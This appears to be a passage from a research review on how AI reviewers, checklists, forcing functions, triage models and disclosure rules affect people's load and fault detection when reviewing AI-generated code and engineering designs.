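AI reviewers give the most direct help, because they point out possible problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this on 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. They planted 48 faults and weaknesses in 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and wrong logic. The developers reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote these complete reviews, and GPT-4 rephrased them.

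| Average result | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's help, the developers reported more problems but no more of the planted ones. The differences in time and confidence weren't significant. Two independent developers rated the extra problems from GPT-4 as less severe on average than the planted ones. One of GPT-4's review comments praised a method's logic and suggested adding code comments to it. In another program, GPT-4 missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

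GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, as they did unaided, they would have reported about 71%. Tufano and colleagues think the developers found so few other problems because the AI review drew their attention to the lines it mentioned. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 mostly found the easy problems, which the developers would have found anyway.

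There is some evidence that the AI review steered developers toward the same lines. Across 24 unaided reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 across 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments overlapped more. A company that assigns two reviewers to a risky change would get less from the second if both started from the same AI review.

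The null result on planted problems is also imprecise. The published estimate is compatible with GPT-4's review doing anything from halving to nearly doubling the odds of finding a given problem. A developer who finds 50% of the problems unaided would find between about 33% and 66% with the review.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT and gave its comments to paid reviewers, who could delete, edit or add to them. With them, the reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than they did alone. The reviewers and the AI critic together caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Invented bugs add extraneous load because reviewers have to disprove them, and McAleese and colleagues warn that they can also mislead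 reviewers into mistakes.

OpenAI's critic caught far more bugs than the human reviewers did, whereas GPT-4 found slightly fewer of the planted problems than the developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues. Yet in both experiments, the person and the AI together found about as many faults as whichever was better alone. If this pattern holds, adding an AI reviewer will help a company find more faults only when the AI is better than the company's engineers at finding the ones that matter.

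It isn't clear whether AI or human reviewers are better today. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real pull requests with known defects, and the best caught about a third of the defects. Comparing them with human reviewers would require a human score on the same pull requests. In the same test, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. An engineer who uses it every day sees mostly useful comments and doesn't see the defects it misses unless she finds them herself, so she could wrongly take a lack of comments as evidence that the code is sound.

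Newer tools are designed to direct reviewers' attention to more serious problems. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) argues that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security. It introduces Spotlight, which ranks the parts of an AI-generated change by severity. The evaluation compares Spotlight's output with comments that human reviewers made on past changes, so it doesn't credit Spotlight for finding faults that all of those reviewers missed.

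Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the AI review only after she has finished her own. The AI review then wouldn't steer her search of the code, and it might still add something. This order would save no time, and it may be unpopular. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment compared preferences, which are a poor guide to whether reviewers overlook faults.

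Project records also don't clearly show whether AI assistants save time. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports that pull requests spent 1 hour in the review phase when someone used GPT and 3 hours otherwise. But developers chose when to use GPT, and may have used it for simpler changes or when they were already working quickly. By contrast, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cites studies in which AI reviewers added comments without shortening the wait.

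### Load, detection and time together

The table compares each aid with the nearest unaided or ordinary alternative in the same experiment.

| Aid | Load | Detection or code quality | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini beside the code (White and colleagues) | Reactions 11.2% slower, ratings unchanged | Faults not tested, comprehension unchanged | Limited by the experimenters |
| Low-probability highlights (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No significant change in ratings | No significant change in tests passed | No saving |
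| Likely-edit highlights (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No significant change in ratings | No significant change in tests passed | Possibly 7% less |
| Highlights with alternatives (Anaya González and colleagues) | Ratings unchanged | 31% fewer vulnerabilities | About 30% more, borderline |
| GPT-4 review (Tufano and colleagues) | Not measured | No more planted problems found | No saving |
| Complete review (Tufano and colleagues) | Not measured | Nearly all planted problems reported | No saving |

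None of these aids clearly lowered load. The unchanged ratings are weak evidence that load stayed the same, because students in the experiment by White and colleagues also gave unchanged ratings while their reactions slowed. HiLDe, for example, could have made people work considerably harder without their noticing. It also led to safer code, so any extra effort might have been worth it.

Developers took at least as long with the complete review, which listed every planted problem, as they did unaided, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better AI reviewer would therefore save them time only if they trusted its list, and with a real tool they can't know that the list is complete. The developers weren't told how accurate the reviews were, so people who had used a reliable tool for months might check less and finish sooner.

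An aid might help more if it supplied facts that the reviewer would otherwise have to look up. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which a tool showed reviewers which other parts of a program a change could affect. Reviewers worked quickly with the tool and found more bugs, though the experiment had only 11 reviewers. Rahman and colleagues call for research on which kinds of evidence, such as test logs, recorded reasons and AI reviews, improve the review of AI-authored changes.

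### Drawings and circuits

Mechanical engineers already use a kind of highlighting. A stress simulation colours a pump bracket from blue to red, and the reviewer looks at the red areas first. These colours should be a better guide than highlights based on a language model's token probabilities, because they have a clear physical meaning. But they can still draw attention away from faults that the simulation doesn't cover, such as a bolt head that no spanner can reach.

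The gear-design tool that Ataei and colleagues tested gave each possible position a percentage, which is closer to a highlight on code. If such a percentage reflects how often similar designs put a gear there, it doesn't show whether the gear can transmit the torque. A design tool would need to label its percentages clearly, and preferably base them on the chance that an engineer will have to change the part.

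Chip designers use coverage reports, which mark the parts of a circuit that no test has exercised. These marks show where evidence is missing, regardless of the model's confidence, and are at least as necessary for an AI-generated design as for a human-written one. Tests can still miss a fault even with full coverage, as the test of the pump function did.

Highlights are also limited to what is on the page. If the drawing of the steel plate doesn't mention the agent's assumption of a static load, a highlighting tool will leave the fatal fault unmarked.

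## Whether smaller changes, checklists and required pauses lower the load

A checklist could remind the engineer reviewing the steel plate to ask whether the load is constant, even if the drawing doesn't specify it. A company can also split large changes, shorten review sessions or make reviewers answer a question before they approve. Researchers tested most of these procedures on human-written code, and some on tasks outside engineering.

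### Smaller changes

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small and two larger changes to an open-source program. People had written the code, and the experimenters planted extra faults in it. The developers found a significantly larger share of the faults in the small change.

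The study included only one small change, so the faults in it may have been easier to find for reasons other than size. But Baum and colleagues cite a similar result from industry. Raz and Yaung (1997) found that inspectors of software designs detected a larger share of the faults when they had less to review.

Project records show that reviewers find more faults in larger changes, but Baum and colleagues explain that these changes also contain more faults. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that reviewers check larger changes more effectively. For example, a reviewer who finds 3 of the 4 faults in a small change and 8 of the 20 in a large one has found more in the large change but missed 12 instead of 1.

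They also measured working memory capacity in 45 of the developers. Developers with more capacity did somewhat better at finding "delocalized" faults, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Capacity made almost no difference for other faults. This fits Sweller's account of intrinsic load.

Splitting a change may not help when its parts depend on each other. Suppose an AI agent thickens the wall of a pump bracket but keeps the old bolts, which are now too short. If the wall and the bolts are in separate requests, each looks fine alone, and the reviewer has to remember the first while reading the second to notice the mismatch. Splitting should therefore help most when it separates unrelated changes. Baum and colleagues cite a user study by Tao and Kim in which this kind of separation improved developers' understanding of code.

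The order of the parts may matter too. Baum and colleagues expected reviewers to work more efficiently when related parts appeared together. The results were in that direction but weren't significant, and the experiment had fewer participants than planned. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which some reviewers read the tests before the main code. They found the same share of faults in the main code as the other reviewers did, and more faults in the tests. This could help when an agent has written both, since a weak test can hide a fault, as it did with the pump function. The finding still needs testing on AI-generated code.

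### Shorter sessions

There is much less evidence for limiting session length. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists decision fatigue among the causes of slower and less effective reviews, but only when summarizing earlier work. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, developers spent a median of 84 minutes on their three reviews, but the experimenters didn't vary the session length.

The case for a time limit therefore rests mainly on the older research on vigilance, where participants couldn't set their own pace. A direct test would give reviewers the same set of designs with known faults, either in one sitting or in several short ones. Shorter sessions don't reduce the total work, so they would not help a reviewer who has too many designs for the week.

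### Checklists

In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022), 70 developers each reviewed three code changes, none of them AI-generated. Some had no guidance, some had an ordinary checklist, and some had a "guided" checklist that a tool presented step by step. A checklist should lower extraneous load because the reviewer no longer has to work out what to look for next. The guided version also divided the review into segments and left out items irrelevant to the code under review.

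Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues report no strong relationship between guidance and performance. The guided checklist was associated with finding more faults in the small change. The ordinary checklist was associated with finding more faults, and finding them faster, in one of the two large changes. Chance could account for some of these results, because there were twelve comparisons (three changes, two checklists and two outcomes). Most participants (71.6%) did not regularly review code, and participants found few faults in any condition, which made it hard to detect a benefit from a checklist.

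Their measurements suggest that a checklist may lower cognitive load, but also that developers with a higher load performed better. This makes sense if the measured load includes the effort a person chooses to put in. A novice who skims the page may report a low load but find no defects. A good procedure would remove the effort of searching for and matching documents, leaving the reviewer more capacity to judge the design. The overall load might then stay the same or rise, so a drop in a workload score is a poor test of whether a checklist works.

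*Less is More* (2022), a paper on security checklists, raises the possibility that items irrelevant to a change make reviewers perform worse. A checklist's fixed order may also suit experienced reviewers poorly, because the reviewers in the think-aloud study by Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues moved through a change opportunistically.

Another worry is that a reviewer will look only for what is on the list. *First Come First Served* (2022) provides a little evidence against this. In its experiment, a comment pointing out one bug didn't lead reviewers to overlook bugs of other types. But a single comment is a weaker cue than a list the reviewer has to complete.

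The most useful checklist items for AI-generated designs, such as "Does every load come from the specification?", would probably come from a record of the agent's own past mistakes, though this is only a proposal.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

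*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which 199 people made decisions with an AI system's help. Forcing functions reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers), but explanations did not. Some overreliance remained, and participants often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. The experiment didn't involve engineering.

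Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI-generated plans in an online experiment. The 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or restructuring the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system supplied a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it.

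Before giving their final feedback, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Average load, measured with a shortened NASA-TLX, did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). The prompts may still have taken some effort. The ratings covered the whole task, which often involved reading more than 1,000 words, so the effort of answering one or two questions could easily have been too small to show up in the ratings.

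Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But the assumptions prompt was not significantly better than no prompt. Part of the difference arose because the what-if group overrelied more than people who had only clicked a button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing load, but these comparisons don't support a claim that strong.

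A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. The table compares the groups' accuracy, meaning how often people correctly reported whether a plan was faulty or sound. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of accurate feedback than with no prompt.

| Prompt | Rank for accuracy, simple comparison | Odds ratio, second analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
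| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 0.45 |
| Both | 2 | 0.67 |
| None | 3 | 1 |
| What-if | 4 | 1.24 |

The second analysis exactly reverses the order, although the paper describes the two as consistent. It also reverses the effect of the tasks, with people less accurate on the faulty plans in the simple comparison but more accurate on them in the second analysis. Most likely, the second analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate ones. If so, the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with no prompt (p = 0.002). Otherwise, the prompt made people less accurate. Only a correction or a repeat of the experiment can settle which is true.

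Uneven dropout is another problem. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished with no prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt, so at least a dozen more people must have dropped out of the assumptions group than the no-prompt group. If those people were less patient, the ones who remained would look more careful even if the prompt had no effect.

Interviews with 12 other people show how the prompt might help. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When prompted for an assumption, this person noticed that the AI had relied on information nobody had given it. The steel plate has the same kind of fault, and an engineer who had to name one assumption behind the stress calculation might well answer "the load is constant" and then check it. However, participants could pick from assumptions that a language model had written,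 and an agent that never considered fatigue might leave that assumption off its list.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box, and that if a company requires a pause but keeps an impossible deadline, reviewers may have less time to think about the most serious cases. Forcing functions therefore seem best reserved for designs where a missed fault would do the most harm.

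In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of developers said they often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. The developers described helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, but not for this one.

### Questions during design

Two experiments in mechanical and structural design used questions to make people think, but the participants were designing rather than reviewing.

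Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Con-Struct*, asked 24 people, most of them students, to design a beam and an L-shaped bracket on a screen. Each structure had to stay within limits on material and bending. One group worked alone, and the other worked with an AI agent that could see the design and its stresses and asked questions such as why adding a joint had reduced the bending.

The group with the agent rated its extraneous load lower, at 2.27 compared with 4 (p = 0.0013), but NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly. The lower load didn't lead to better designs. In the bracket task, three people with the agent met both limits, compared with six without it. The people with the agent also had less time to design, because the tool locked the design during conversations.

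In a final test, which was closer to review, participants saw ten pairs of structures and chose the one in each pair that would bend less. The group that had used the agent averaged 5.9 correct answers and the other group averaged 6.2, compared with 5 expected from guessing. People who had used the agent were more likely to explain their choices with terms such as "load transfer", and fewer of them said they were unsure. The same effect in a design review would make the reviewer sound more convincing but no better at spotting a weak structure.

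*Con-Struct* also can't show that the questions lowered the load, because the agent gave advice as well, such as where to add a joint. The other group had nobody to ask, and half of them said they would have liked more help or information. An agent that only gave advice might have lowered extraneous load just as much.

In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 20 trained mechanical engineers who were new to generative design software. The engineers specified an engine bracket, and the software generated the shape. Some worked alone, while others had a voice assistant, secretly operated by a person, that asked reflective questions or encouraged them to plan and sketch.

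The engineers with an assistant produced more feasible designs. Questions that led them to sketch or imagine the forces helped them think through the loads. But questions alone helped less when engineers had already settled on a wrong assumption, and the assistants sometimes increased overreliance.

A reviewer who believes the plate's load is static might answer "yes" to "Have you considered the loads?" and move on. The question "How many times a day does the load change?" would be harder to answer without looking at the machine.

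### Sorting the queue by predicted effort

Triage determines which designs get a full review, but it doesn't change the work of reviewing a design. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, built a triage model from 33,707 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Triage is one of the few procedures that researchers have studied on AI-generated work.

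The model predicts whether a pull request will be in the top 20% by total number of reviews and comments. It uses only information available at submission, including the number of lines and files changed, the file types, the programming language, the agent, the length of the description and whether the description contains a plan.

Dao and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen lower-effort one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on projects it hadn't seen. Ranking by the number of changed lines alone scored 0.93 and 0.65, so a company could predict effort within its own projects almost as well by counting lines.

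Reviewers who read only the 20% of pull requests that the model ranks highest would see 69% of those that take a lot of effort to review. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests take that much effort, 138 of them would get a full review and 62 would be among the rest.

The more serious risk is that the model predicts how many comments a change will receive rather than how many faults it contains. If reviewers all missed a subtle fault, the pull request received few comments, and the model learned to rate similar changes as easy. The pump function that discarded zero readings is short, tidy and touches one file, so the model would probably rank it near the bottom.

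The data also include many changes that people can hardly have reviewed. Of the agents' pull requests, 28.3% merged within a minute, which Dao and colleagues interpret as success on narrow tasks, but it could also mean that nobody reviewed them. If a company used the model for a year and then retrained it on its own records, the problem would get worse, because changes sent to light review would attract fewer comments and look even safer.

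When Dao and colleagues read some of the cases that the model had missed, they found that many were small changes that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with subjective feedback. They recommend flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly rejecting complex ones that lack a plan, and closing those that stay inactive for 14 days. They did not test whether these rules save effort or let more faults through.

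Predicted effort is useful for scheduling, since a reviewer can set aside a morning for a large change. The likely harm from a fault is a better guide to how carefully to review. A two-line change to the force limit on a press should get a full review even if the model predicts no comments. A company could also fully review a random sample of the "easy" changes and count the faults its triage missed.

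### Approving the plan first

An engineer can also check an agent's plan before the agent generates anything. For the steel plate, the plan might be "apply a constant load of 2 kN, check the bending stress, choose a thickness". She could read that in seconds and ask about load cycles before there was a drawing to review.

There is indirect support for having agents write plans. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback if its description contained a plan. But the researchers detected plans by searching for words such as "plan:" and "steps:", and people who have their agents write plans may also be more careful in other ways. Catalan and colleagues observed engineers paying more attention to the agent's plan than to its later output, so a plan may be a good place to put decisions that need human judgement.

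None of this shows that approving plans reduces the load of the later review or the number of missed faults. People can accept a plausible plan as uncritically as a plausible design, which is why Ghosh and colleagues added their prompts. In their experiment, the draft always followed the plan, but a real agent may depart from it. The final reviewer would then have to check the result against the plan as well as the requirements. An engineer who approved the plan and also reviews the design will probably miss any wrong assumption she accepted in the plan.

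### Automated checks before human review

Running tests and analysis tools before human review should remove some extraneous load, since the reviewer won't have to point out unused inputs or missing dimensions. This works best if the author has to deal with the findings before asking for a review. In *Level Up!*, 45% of developers said they frequently saw AI-generated review comments that the author hadn't responded to, and 48% reported encouraging people to engage with such comments. When comments go unanswered, the reviewer has to judge them as well as the design.

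*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that some claims are hard to check. Software can confirm the plate's 150 MPa, but someone still has to find out how the machine loads it. Automation bias could also cancel some of the benefit if reviewers read less because the checks passed. An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers the same designs with and without the check results, and counting how many faults they find that the checks can't detect.

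### Disclosure rules

Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who looked at the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found policies on AI-generated contributions in 118. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

Rahman and colleagues also cite research by Chen and colleagues, in which projects with explicit policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, because projects with active maintainers are probably more likely both to write a policy and to discuss changes at length.

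Disclosure alone may do little to improve detection, and some engineers have a reason to hide their use of AI. A rule could also require facts that a reviewer can use, such as the instructions given to the agent, the assumptions it made, the checks a person has already done and the name of someone who will answer questions. The practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted similar information before they put effort into a review.
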